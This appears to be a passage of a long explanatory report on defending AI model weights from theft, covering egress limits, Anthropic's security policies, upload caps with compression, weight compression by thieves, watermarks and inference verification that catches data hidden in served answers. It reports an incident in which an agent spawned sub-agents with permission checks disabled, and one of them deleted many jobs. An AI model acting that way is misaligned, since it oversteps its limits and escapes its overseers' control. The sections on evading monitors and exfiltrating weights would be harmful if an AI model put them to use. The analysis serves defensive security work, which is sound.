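A bandwidth limit only delays a patient thief, so somebody has to notice the theft during the delay. Monitoring software usually measures how much each machine normally sends and raises an alarm when the volume goes well above that. If the security team needs a time *T* to notice and cut the connection, the thief can take at most *b* + *r·T*. In the example above, a response within a day would limit the loss to 96.4 GB, less than a fifth of the file. In effect, Anthropic hopes to make this quantity too small to be useful to a thief in 2025 and after. How low the limit must be to achieve that is a separate question.

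The two defences support each other. If a thief uses the whole allowance, legitimate transfers have to queue and people are likely to complain. Staying close to normal volumes may avoid the alarm, but it makes the theft much slower. If a machine usually sends 20 GB a day and the alarm sounds at 40 GB, an extra 15 GB a day would not trigger it, but the 500 GB file would take more than a month. Tracking totals over weeks as well as days helps to catch this kind of theft, as does a stable workload. On a research cluster that sends 5 GB one day and 300 GB the next, an alarm set high enough to keep false alarms tolerable will miss a good deal of theft.

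A company has to find out what data is leaving its network and why before it can set a limit or an alarm. Anthropic reported that introducing the limits forced it to understand how data flowed out of its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This is plausible even if the limits were still generous, because an unexplained transfer is suspicious only if the company can explain its other transfers.

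### Which attackers the standard covers

The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4 came out, applies this requirement to politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. It also covers state programmes, but only if they use broad techniques that do not target Anthropic specifically.

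The standard excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, whether through new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit software flaws nobody else knows about. The SolarWinds attackers, who used a new method and picked their victims individually, would presumably be excluded.

Anthropic's standard covers only "basic" insiders, whom a footnote defines as those who have no access to systems that process the weights and cannot request it. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to such systems or can request it for a limited time. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so the standard promises protection against a dishonest accountant but not against a dishonest engineer who works on the servers. RAND, by contrast, included insiders among the attackers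 that its SL3 is supposed to stop.

Anthropic introduced the wider exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3. Until then, according to its policy page, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the change a minor revision. Critics suspected that Anthropic made it because it could not meet the old requirement in time, but no public evidence shows whether they were right.

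The exclusion means that Anthropic does not promise its controls will stop these insiders, though the controls still hinder them. Two-party authorization is aimed largely at people who can request access, and a bandwidth limit slows insiders as much as anyone else. Outside criminals often break in by taking over the account of somebody who already has access, so a standard meant to stop them must also stop someone using a hijacked engineer's account, even if it need not stop the engineer.

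### The dispute over cloud providers

Copies of Claude's weights also run on machines that Anthropic does not control, in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer the model to their own customers. In November 2025, shortly after the announcement that Microsoft would host Claude, a critic of Anthropic argued publicly that this probably put the company in breach of its own policy.

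The critic's argument starts from Anthropic's policy, which covers attacks by corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations with AI businesses that would gain from a competitor's weights. A team backed by a senior executive could have almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude, and might alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Protecting data in use from someone who can open the computer is very difficult. Anthropic had published a paper on the protections this would require, and many of them were not standard practice in data centres. The critic concluded that Anthropic is probably not "highly protected" against a kind of attacker that its policy covers.

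None of Anthropic's exclusions clearly applies to such a team. It would not be working for a state, and it would have little need for an unknown software flaw to get into its own company's building. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders would cover it only if "insiders" includes people at other companies.

The critic thought such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at roughly 6 per cent. A cloud provider caught stealing from a customer would face criminal charges and lose the trust of its other customers. The critic's main complaint was that Anthropic had promised something it could not deliver, and that a policy is of little use if it does not bind the company.

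Anthropic's staff gave replies that are not entirely consistent. A senior security official said that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, without exception, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Another employee said that the May 2025 footnote put the scenario outside the policy. He used "insiders" as security specialists often do, to mean anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them. When pressed, he said he meant authorized access to the weights. By that definition, the policy covered people at a provider who could reach the machines but lacked this authorization. He believed Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know all the details.

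Defenders of the cloud companies added that physical access to a server does not necessarily allow someone to read its data. Amazon's Nitro system, for instance, gives Amazon's own staff no way to log in to a customer's machine, and an outside security firm that reviewed the design found no gaps in that claim. The critic replied that a design that keeps operators from logging in may still fail against a skilled team that has the hardware in its possession.

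The critic has the better case on the wording. The footnote in the policy is attached to the words "internal employees", which do not naturally describe Amazon's data centre managers. It also refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which is broader than authorized access to the weights, and the Anthropic employee said he was not sure why the policy used that phrase. Outsiders cannot settle the facts, because they depend on contracts and hardware that Anthropic will not describe.

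Egress bandwidth limits and binary allowlisting would do little against a malicious provider. The provider owns the network equipment, so it could change a network-level limit, and someone who physically removed data from a machine would bypass the limit. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its partners must have equivalent security controls and named nine kinds, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access. The list was not meant to be complete, but it mentions neither control.

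### What Anthropic said in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. An appendix on how the company protects its model weights lists ten notable controls, starting with egress limits, two-party approval and allowlisting. Anthropic repeated the list in its first general Risk Report later that month.

Anthropic no longer described the egress limits as "preliminary", but it still gave no figure. It said the limits were meant to make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". That is a weaker aim than making such a theft very difficult, and Anthropic did not say whether it had reached the 2025 goal. Several other controls on the list make up for weaknesses in a simple bandwidth cap. One blocks writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. Another rejects sensitive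 operations from unapproved network locations, which is meant to make a stolen password useless on the thief's own computer.

Anthropic had strengthened its claim about allowlisting to say that only approved software can run on employees' devices, "regardless of how it arrives". This leaves open whether an approved interpreter can still run unapproved scripts, and it covers employees' devices, not the servers that hold the weights.

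The interpreter gap matters more at Anthropic than at most companies because its staff use AI agents heavily. In the same report, Anthropic said that most users let its coding agent, Claude Code, make changes and run simple commands without asking. When the agent did ask, human review was weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Only some autonomous agents ran in sandboxes that limited them to an approved list of websites, so Anthropic had a second AI model check a sample of the agents' actions afterwards. This check can reveal a harmful script but does not stop it from running.

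Anthropic completely rewrote the policy around these controls on 24 February, as version 3.0. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out required protections for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not provide them in time. The new one relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi called flexibility its fundamental design principle and said that the change broke promises many people had relied on. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, follows the same plan, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. The risk reports still describe ASL-3 security, but there is less of a fixed test for judging that description.

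In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its processes, including security, that reflected a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models". It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of capability.

The second general Risk Report came out in August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on a security blog, the report lists the same ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. In February, only the entry on two-party approval had a redaction. Anthropic may have found more exceptions or become more willing to admit that they exist. Readers cannot tell whether the egress limits or the allowlist have caveats, but at least one of the two probably does.

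In August, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the threats its security covers, and said that no frontier developer could stop such states. Under its 2025 policy, it had planned to require protection against theft by states once AI could dramatically speed up AI development. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, attackers benefit from AI faster than defences mature, and the incentive to steal the weights grows as the company restricts other ways to exploit its models. For example, a customer blocked from using Claude for something dangerous, or from training a rival model on its answers, has more reason to want the weights.

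The August report describes an incident that an allowlist of programs would not have prevented, assuming that the agent software was approved. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's agents, so it learned of the incident only from the deletions. It believes that the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Nothing suggests that the agents accessed any weights. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping permission checks, but monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

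### OpenAI's policy and the European code

OpenAI's best-known measure restricts where its systems can send data rather than how fast they can send it. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had adopted a "deny-by-default" egress policy, which blocked its systems from connecting to the internet without explicit approval. The company also kept some of its proprietary technology on computers with no outside connection.

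A rule of this kind stops a thief from sending even a small file to an unapproved server, which a bandwidth limit would allow. But it doesn't limit how much data can leave through an approved connection, so a company needs both. The rule also has to cover the right machines. The TanStack malware still took credentials from OpenAI in May 2026, perhaps because the policy didn't cover the two infected devices or because the malware used a permitted route.

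The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in the same month as the report on OpenAI, is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, gives output rate limiting as an example of how to harden the software interfaces through which people and programs reach unreleased weights. This restricts how much an interface can return, so it is closer to RAND's capped environment for researchers than to Anthropic's limit at the edge of a network. The code does not set a figure for the limit, and developers can choose another method that achieves the same objective.

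Under the same part of the code, developers should explicitly authorize the software and people that can access the weights. For software, this is a form of allowlisting on the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic has described its own allowlist only for employees' devices.

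## The proposal to make weights too large to upload

An egress limit must leave room for the data that the servers send out in ordinary service. For a chatbot this can be very little, because its answers are text. A page of plain text takes about 3 kilobytes, so a 1 TB weights file equals about 330 million pages. In February 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, proposed a defence based on this difference in size.

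Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that the total data a developer's best model sends out while in service might be smaller than its weights, or at least not much larger. The developer could then cap the total volume leaving its inference servers at a level high enough for customers' answers but too low for the weights. Even an intruder who had taken over every server could not send out the full weights, provided that the equipment counting the bytes was outside the servers and beyond the intruder's reach. Counting the bytes on a cable is much simpler than keeping intruders off a large system.

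The cap only prevents copying over the network. Intruders could still run the model unmonitored on the developer's machines, which Greenblatt considered a serious problem but less bad than losing the weights. They could try to train a smaller imitation of the model inside the data centre and send that out, though this would occupy many chips for a long time and somebody would probably notice. An accomplice could also carry the weights out on a disk, but Greenblatt thought forcing thieves into physical attacks would be "a big win".

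Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25 per cent chance of guaranteeing, at fairly low cost, that nobody could extract the weights without a physical attack. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that compressing the output and restricting uploads is a useful line of defence even without that guarantee. He wrote that he was "not a security expert", that specialists had not reviewed the post, and that he had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours thinking about the topic. These odds are informed guesses, because much of the answer depends on usage figures that only the AI developers have.

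### How long a capped theft takes

Even if the cap is too high to rule out theft, it still slows the thief down:

time = weight size ÷ (permitted rate × share the thief can use)

A thief using all of a 1 gigabit-per-second connection could send a 1 TB file in about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the same file would take 9.3 days. If the thief could use only 1 per cent of that slower connection, it would take 2.5 years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

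A thief can use only a limited share of outbound traffic because customers still expect their answers. Greenblatt thought that an intruder would struggle to fake a huge amount of customer traffic for months unnoticed. Tampering with real answers would make them worse, and customers might complain. The 1 per cent figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. How reliably a developer can detect data hidden in answers is a separate problem.

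It also assumes that the developer checks what kind of data is leaving. Suppose the cap is 10 megabits per second and customers use 6 on average. A thief who could send any kind of data through the spare 4 megabits per second would have the file in 23 days. The developer therefore has to keep the cap close to real demand, which is awkward for a popular service whose traffic doubles in the afternoon or after a product launch.

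### Output compared with weights

Greenblatt based this low estimate of output on the economics of training. The Chinchilla scaling law, a rule of thumb that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, suggests that a developer gets the best model for a given training budget by using about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. A developer that expected customers to use vastly more tokens than the model was trained on would do better to spend more on training and offer a better model. Greenblatt therefore expected the total use of a company's best model to be at most ten to a hundred times its training text, and possibly much less.

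Whether a volume limit can work then depends on a ratio:

output ÷ weights = (tokens sent out per parameter × bits per token) ÷ bits per parameter

Suppose customers use as many tokens as the developer used in training, 20 per parameter, and a tenth of them leave the data centre as answers. If each of those 2 tokens per parameter takes a tenth of a bit after heavy compression, the output is 0.2 bits per parameter. Weights stored at 8 bits per parameter are 40 times larger, so the developer can set a cap that easily accommodates customers' answers but lets out only a small fraction of the weights. But if customers use a hundred times as many tokens, at the top of Greenblatt's range, the output is two and a half times the size of the weights, and any cap high enough to let the answers out would also let the weights out.

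The Chinchilla rule also fits some models poorly. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of customers. Qwen2-1.5B, for example, has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, or about 4,700 per parameter. A volume limit protects such models least, because their files are small and they produce a lot of output. Greenblatt acknowledged that his scheme would protect a company's cheaper models less well, and was unsure how much that mattered.

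### Sending the same answers in fewer bits

Plain text takes about 32 bits per token. Greenblatt hoped to reduce this to 0.1 bits by compressing the strong model's answers using a weaker model, copies of which the developer would keep inside and outside the protected data centre.

When a customer asks a question, computers outside the protected area give it a number and pass it in. The strong model writes an answer. Before each token, the weak model inside estimates how likely every possible next token is, and an encoder uses these estimates to compress the answer into a short string of bits. The string leaves the data centre with the question's number. Outside, the second copy of the weak model makes the same estimates, and a decoder uses them to recover the answer exactly.

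The technique is called arithmetic coding, and it spends few bits on tokens that the weak model could have guessed:

bits for a token = −log₂(probability the weak model gave it)

A token takes 1 bit to encode if the weak model gave it a probability of 50 per cent, about 0.014 bits at 99 per cent, and 6.6 bits at 1 per cent. If the weak model gives 99 per cent to 95 tokens in a passage of 100 and 10 per cent to the other five, the passage takes about 18 bits, or 0.18 per token, and almost all of those bits encode the five unlikely tokens.

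The weak model has to be one whose theft the developer could accept, since the cap does not protect the copy kept outside it. Greenblatt suggested an open model or an older one, such as GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 for compressing GPT-5's answers. The developer would train the weak model to imitate the strong one, and the strong one to write briefly and predictably. Training the strong model this way needs care, because customers pay for it since it sometimes gives answers the weak one would not.

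The developer also has to run the weak model twice for every answer, and both copies must calculate exactly the same probabilities, which different chips do not always do. Chatbots display their answers as they write them, which means sending many tiny messages. Greenblatt proposed sending ten tokens at a time for a batch of, say, 128 customers. At 0.1 bits per token, such a message contains about 130 bits of content. The internet's usual protocols add at least 320 bits of addressing and bookkeeping, so he assumed that the developer would write its own protocol.

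Fabien Roger tested the compression for Redwood Research on Pythia, a family of small open models. He trained a larger Pythia model to answer instructions, trained a smaller one to imitate it, and measured how well the smaller one predicted new answers. Its predictions were good enough to compress the answers to less than 1 bit per token, and compression improved as both models grew. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that scale alone would bring the figure below 0.1, though training the larger model to be predictable might help. The larger model in this test always chose its most likely token. Commercial chatbots usually add some randomness, and Greenblatt was not certain which compression scheme would suit them best. A saving of more than 30-fold on plain text is therefore well supported for small models, but the 320-fold saving he called plausible has not been demonstrated.

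The developer can also keep much of the text on its servers. Customers already have their own questions and documents, which probably make up most of what a model processes, so the servers need not send them back. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and customers seldom need to see it. They also seldom need the rejected drafts when a model writes several answers and picks the best, or an AI agent's notes to itself. Greenblatt wanted the developer to store this hidden text and have another AI check it, since neither customers nor staff would normally read it.

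Staff are another source of outbound data because they run large experiments and want to see the results. Greenblatt's solution was to put their machines in an intermediate data centre next to the one with the weights. Researchers could then analyse huge amounts of output there, and only their conclusions would have to pass through the outermost cap.

An AI developer could hardly apply a tight volume limit without first moving its engineers' AI-assisted work next to the weights, and the engineers would have to accept working on remote machines. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the company's internal AI tools for developers were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. If a tenth of that left the protected area as plain text, it would be 1.2 TB a day, the size of a large model. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's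 top token user* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the company's heaviest internal user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. A tenth of that as plain text is 40 GB, four-fifths of what RAND's SL5 benchmark would let out of an entire isolated network.

### The GPT-6 estimate and the traffic of 2026

Greenblatt tried out his argument on GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. He assumed that a compressed GPT-4 took up 1 TB and that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters, which made GPT-6 a 100 TB file. For its output, he imagined GPT-6 writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth:

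8 × 10¹⁴ tokens × 0.1 bits ÷ 8 = 10¹³ bytes, or 10 TB

That is a tenth of the weights. As a check, he took Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day and assumed that a tenth came from GPT-4 and that this amount would grow tenfold with each generation. This gave about 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens for GPT-6 over six months, a quarter of his first figure.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 bits per token. At 1 bit per token, which is closer to what Roger measured, the books would take up 100 TB, the same size as the weights.

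Demand has grown quickly since then. American Bazaar quotes Altman as saying in June 2026 that the average person worldwide uses about 100,000 tokens a month. If so, the average person now uses as many tokens each month as Greenblatt's imaginary book contains, though that counts all companies' models together. The 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month that Pichai reported in May would be 400,000 per person from Google alone, so Altman was presumably counting differently or speaking loosely.

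The best figures for commercial use cover APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* gives 6 billion tokens a minute for OpenAI in October 2025, twenty times as many as two years earlier. Google (2025) reported 7 billion a minute that autumn. Google's figure passed 16 billion in early 2026, according to *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). It was nearly 32 billion in October, more than four times as high as a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

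However, these figures count tokens processed, and a volume limit only has to allow for the tokens that leave. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cautions that such totals mainly measure computing effort. Reasoning in particular inflates the totals. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* cites an estimate that the reasoning model Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor. If nearly all the additional tokens are reasoning, the developer could keep about 16 of every 17 tokens inside.

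Model weights have apparently not grown as large as Greenblatt assumed. Anthropic described its own as "multi-terabyte" in February 2026, which suggests a few terabytes rather than 100. Greenblatt later found his strategy somewhat less compelling because developers, especially OpenAI, had turned to smaller models that reason for longer. He thought this weakened the strategy only to a limited extent, since the reasoning doesn't have to leave the data center.

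Google does not publish the size of its models, how much of its traffic goes to the strongest one, or how much of that traffic is output. A rough estimate can assume a 5 TB model that is in service for six months at a company with Google's October API traffic. If the model handles a tenth of the company's tokens and a tenth of those are output, it sends out about 84 trillion tokens in that time.

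| Bits per token | Data sent in six months | Compared with the 5 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (plain text) | 336 TB | 67 times as much |
| 1 (about what Roger's test achieved) | 10.5 TB | Twice as much |
| 0.1 (Greenblatt's hope) | 1 TB | A fifth as much |

The answers to customers are therefore far too large for a strict volume limit if the company sends them as plain text. With the compression Roger achieved, their total size is within a factor of about two of the size of the weights. With the compression Greenblatt hoped for, the strict limit works. The result depends just as much on the two assumed shares. If the strongest model handled half of the traffic instead of a tenth, even the most compressed output would be slightly larger than the weights. The calculation also excludes Google's search engine and apps, which accounted for roughly three-quarters of its tokens in May.

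A large company serves its model from many data centres. If ten equal sites share the work, each sends out a tenth of the data but holds a complete copy of the weights, so the ratio of weight size to outbound data is ten times higher at each site. An intruder who controls several sites could send a different piece of the file from each, so splitting the work helps only if it is hard to break into several sites at once. Frequent new releases also help, because each model has less time to send out data, but the developer must then delete the old weights or keep protecting them.

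### Images, voice and video

Greenblatt wrote about text, but other kinds of output are much larger. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated how much data an average user might receive each day. The last column below shows how few users it takes to reach 1 TB.

| Daily use per person | Data per person | People whose daily use adds up to 1 TB |
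|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 33 million |
| 1 image | 1.5 megabytes | 670,000 |
| 30 minutes of speech | 29 megabytes | 35,000 |
| 30 minutes of video | 1.1 gigabytes | 890 |

Google's users had generated more than 50 billion images with its Nano Banana models by May 2026, according to Pichai. At 1.5 MB each, those images total more than 75,000 TB, thousands of times the size of any plausible weights file. A limit on outbound volume is pointless on a server that sends out such images directly.

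Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model from the systems that produce bulky output. For example, the language model would write a sentence, and a less valuable model on another machine would turn it into speech. The tight limit would apply to the internal connection between them, which carries only text. This suits voice assistants better than models that generate images or video themselves, which are becoming more common. In May 2026 Google introduced Gemini Omni, a family of models meant to produce any type of output from any type of input, starting with video. A developer might be able to send out a compact code and have a decoder elsewhere produce the pixels, but even a compactly encoded video is likely to be far larger than a page of text.

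### How far a thief can shrink the weights

A volume limit has to be lower than the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file the developer uses. Ordinary quantisation has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a copy that runs badly at first and needs some computing to restore, as long as restoring it costs much less than training a new model. Brown and colleagues measured how much smaller a copy could be under these conditions.

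They tested two open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, where random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Both models normally use 16 bits per parameter.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
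| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5% |

In the paper's main result, the smaller model was compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and lost only 1.6 percentage points on the exam. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. When an existing method was used for comparison to compress the model to the same size, the model did no better than guessing. The exam score slightly understates the loss, however. On ordinary web text, the compressed model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

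The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points when compressed about tenfold. That put it below the small model's best compressed versions, so a thief would have done better to steal the small model. Brown and colleagues used far less computing to restore the larger model, which may explain part of the loss.

They also suggest that a 160-fold reduction may be possible for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, at 0.1 bits per parameter. This figure is much less certain because they lacked the resources to test whether the compressed model could still perform tasks. They found that the compressed weights differed very little from the originals, but a small average error in the weights does not guarantee a working model. Within the Pythia family, larger models had smaller errors at a given level of compression, which is a reason to worry about frontier models. However, the task results for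 the two Qwen2 models do not support the idea that bigger models compress better.

The 16-fold figure would shorten the 1 TB example considerably:

| Permitted rate | Share the thief can use | Full 1 TB file | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 100% | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 100% | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 1% | 2.5 years | 58 days |

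The last column assumes that the 1 TB file stores its weights at 16 bits per parameter. Many companies already use 8 bits, which leaves a thief less to gain from compression. An 8-bit file of 1 TB would shrink about sevenfold at 1.15 bits per parameter, so the theft would take about 133 days instead of 58. RAND's advice to treat a model as at most a tenth of its actual size had also allowed for much of this compression.

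Whether 58 days is long enough depends on the developer's chance of noticing. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with this probability:

chance of success = (1 − *p*)^*T*

The paper assumes a careful thief and sets *p*, the developer's chance of noticing the theft each day, at 0.1 per cent. The 2.5-year theft then succeeds about 40 per cent of the time and the 58-day theft 94 per cent of the time. If *p* is 1 per cent, the longer theft almost never succeeds, but the shorter one still does in 56 per cent of cases. The paper acknowledges that the formula is a simplification, since a thief who sends more data per day should be easier to catch.

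The paper applies this reasoning to a model of about GPT-4's supposed size, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 3.6 TB. It assumes that the thief can use at most a tenth of the output to at most 0.2 per cent of the service's users. That is 0.02 per cent of everything the service sends, much less than the 1 per cent in the example above. At those maximums, the formula gives more than 16 years to send out the full file through text alone, and about six months after 32-fold compression. If each user also gets one image a day, the times fall to four months and less than four days. Adding images therefore shortens the theft slightly more than compression does. Neither Qwen2 model was compressed as much as 32-fold without a substantial loss.

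If a thief compresses the weights, Greenblatt's cap may no longer guarantee that they can't be stolen, but it can still make the theft very slow. In the six-month example, a 16-fold reduction turns the 5 TB model into a file of about 310 GB. Even the most compressed customer traffic, at 1 TB, is about three times that size, so a cap that permits the service no longer rules out the theft. But a thief who could use only 1 per cent of that traffic would still need about 15 years, or 17 days if the company sent its answers as plain text. Greenblatt's GPT-6 estimate of 100 TB was already for compressed weights, though he did not specify how strong the compression was. If a thief could shrink them by a further factor of 16, to about 6 TB, they would be smaller than the 10 TB of output.

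### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three ways to change the weights so that theft is harder or easier to trace.

One approach was to train the model further so that its weights would compress less well. A copy of a small Qwen model trained this way needed about 3 to 10 per cent more data to keep the same quality. In the 1 TB example, this would extend the upload from 58 days to between 60 and 64, which hardly justifies the effort unless later versions work much better.

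Another was a moving target, an idea that Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris had suggested in 2023. A neural network gives the same answers if its owner rearranges certain weights in a consistent way. If the developer does this every few minutes, pieces that a thief copied at different times should no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo the rearrangement. In a test, they easily recovered a usable layer of a model, though recovering all the layers at once was much harder. They also tried adding random noise to the weights, which made the thief's reconstruction less accurate but also worsened the model's exam results. They expected a skilled attacker to filter out the noise. They concluded that the moving target is not enough on its own.

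They considered a forensic watermark the most promising of the three. The developer makes tiny changes to many weights, which together encode when and where it made that copy. If each data centre receives a differently marked copy, investigators can use the mark in a stolen file to identify which data centre it came from and when the copy was made. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and the researchers could still read it without error after training the model further. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. They also started the further training from uncompressed weights, whereas a thief with limited bandwidth would probably have compressed the file first.

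A watermark does not stop a copy from spreading, as in the Mistral case. The developer also needs the stolen weights to read the mark. It can get them if someone posts them on a public website, but probably not if a foreign intelligence service keeps them on its own machines.

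## Checking served outputs for hidden data

An inference server has to send answers to customers even under a tight limit on outbound data, and an intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Some of the estimates above, such as 2.5 years for a 1 TB file, assumed that the thief could use only 1 per cent of the permitted traffic. Inference verification, which checks that the model produced the answer a server sent, is a way to enforce such a limit.

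### Filtering out improbable text

The simplest check looks only at the text. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed running a small language model over everything that leaves the data centre and flagging whatever it finds improbable. The measure is called perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average bits per token)

The bits are counted as in Greenblatt's compression scheme, so if the small model gave every token in a text a probability of 25 per cent (2 bits each), the text has a perplexity of 4. Raw weights written out as characters would have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

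The filter takes little compute, and the developer can run it after sending the answers, so customers don't have to wait. The developer can also tolerate many false alarms. Karvonen calculated that if the developer let 100 megabytes of flagged text through every day, an attacker would still need 20,000 days to steal a 2 TB model.

The filter's weakness is that text with hidden data can still read naturally. A critic of the proposal added that compressing the answers and lowering the cap on outbound traffic works better, because it limits how much a thief can take whatever the text looks like. Karvonen replied that the filter works best against an intruder who controls only some of the machines, and that a developer could use both methods.

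### Replaying an answer

A stronger check makes use of the way a language model picks its words. The model gives every possible next token a score, and software called a sampler chooses among them with the help of random numbers. The numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. In a common method, the Gumbel-max trick, the sampler adds a random number to each score and takes the highest total:

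chosen token = the one with the largest (score + temperature × random number)

The temperature is a setting that controls how much chance matters. At a temperature of 1, the choice after "Tomorrow will be" might look like this:

| Candidate | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| mild | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| wet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

"Cold" has a higher probability under the model, but sampling with this seed produces "mild". A server that sends "cold" has not followed the seed, even though the sentence reads naturally and would pass a perplexity filter.

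*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check served outputs for hidden data. The developer fixes the seed for each request in advance. A gateway outside the inference server records the prompt, the seed, the model version and the answer sent. A separate, trusted machine picks some of these records at random and works out which token the seed prescribed at each position. Tokens that differ from the prescribed ones count as evidence of tampering.

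The trusted machine reads the prompt and the served answer in a single pass and calculates, for each position, what should have come next given the prompt and the served words before it. It does not write a fresh answer, because one different word near the beginning would change everything after it. Models process text about 3 to 10 times faster when they read it than when they write it, so a replay takes much less computing time than the original answer.

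The developer also needs to replay only a sample of the answers. If a thief has altered 1 per cent of all answers, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one altered answer, however many the service sends, but recognising that answer as altered is harder.

### Why honest servers differ

A single token that differs from the replay doesn't prove that something is wrong. Honest servers sometimes produce different tokens too, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004 at each step and rounds it to 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

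GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, round the results of billions of additions, so the order of the additions can slightly change the output. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models give varying answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where chance should play no part. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different sub-network, which may make the difference much larger.

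Rounding matters only when two candidates are almost tied. It could reverse the order of totals of 4.000 and 3.999, but is very unlikely to reverse the 4.0 and 3.2 in the example. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a score called Token-DiFR, which measures how far the served token's total falls below the winner's. It reports that over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly on replay, and that where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates.

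To measure how much outputs vary between honest runs, the researchers ran the same models on two types of Nvidia chip, on one chip or four at a time, and with two software packages. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the packages caused differences about as large as those from deliberately storing part of the model's working memory less precisely. The researchers left that package out of their main honest baseline. A developer must also decide which set-ups to accept as honest, and each noisy one it accepts gives a thief more room to hide data.

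The developer could instead remove the noise. Thinking Machines showed that special software can make results repeat exactly on fixed hardware, but large services often mix chip types and software versions.

### How much can still get through

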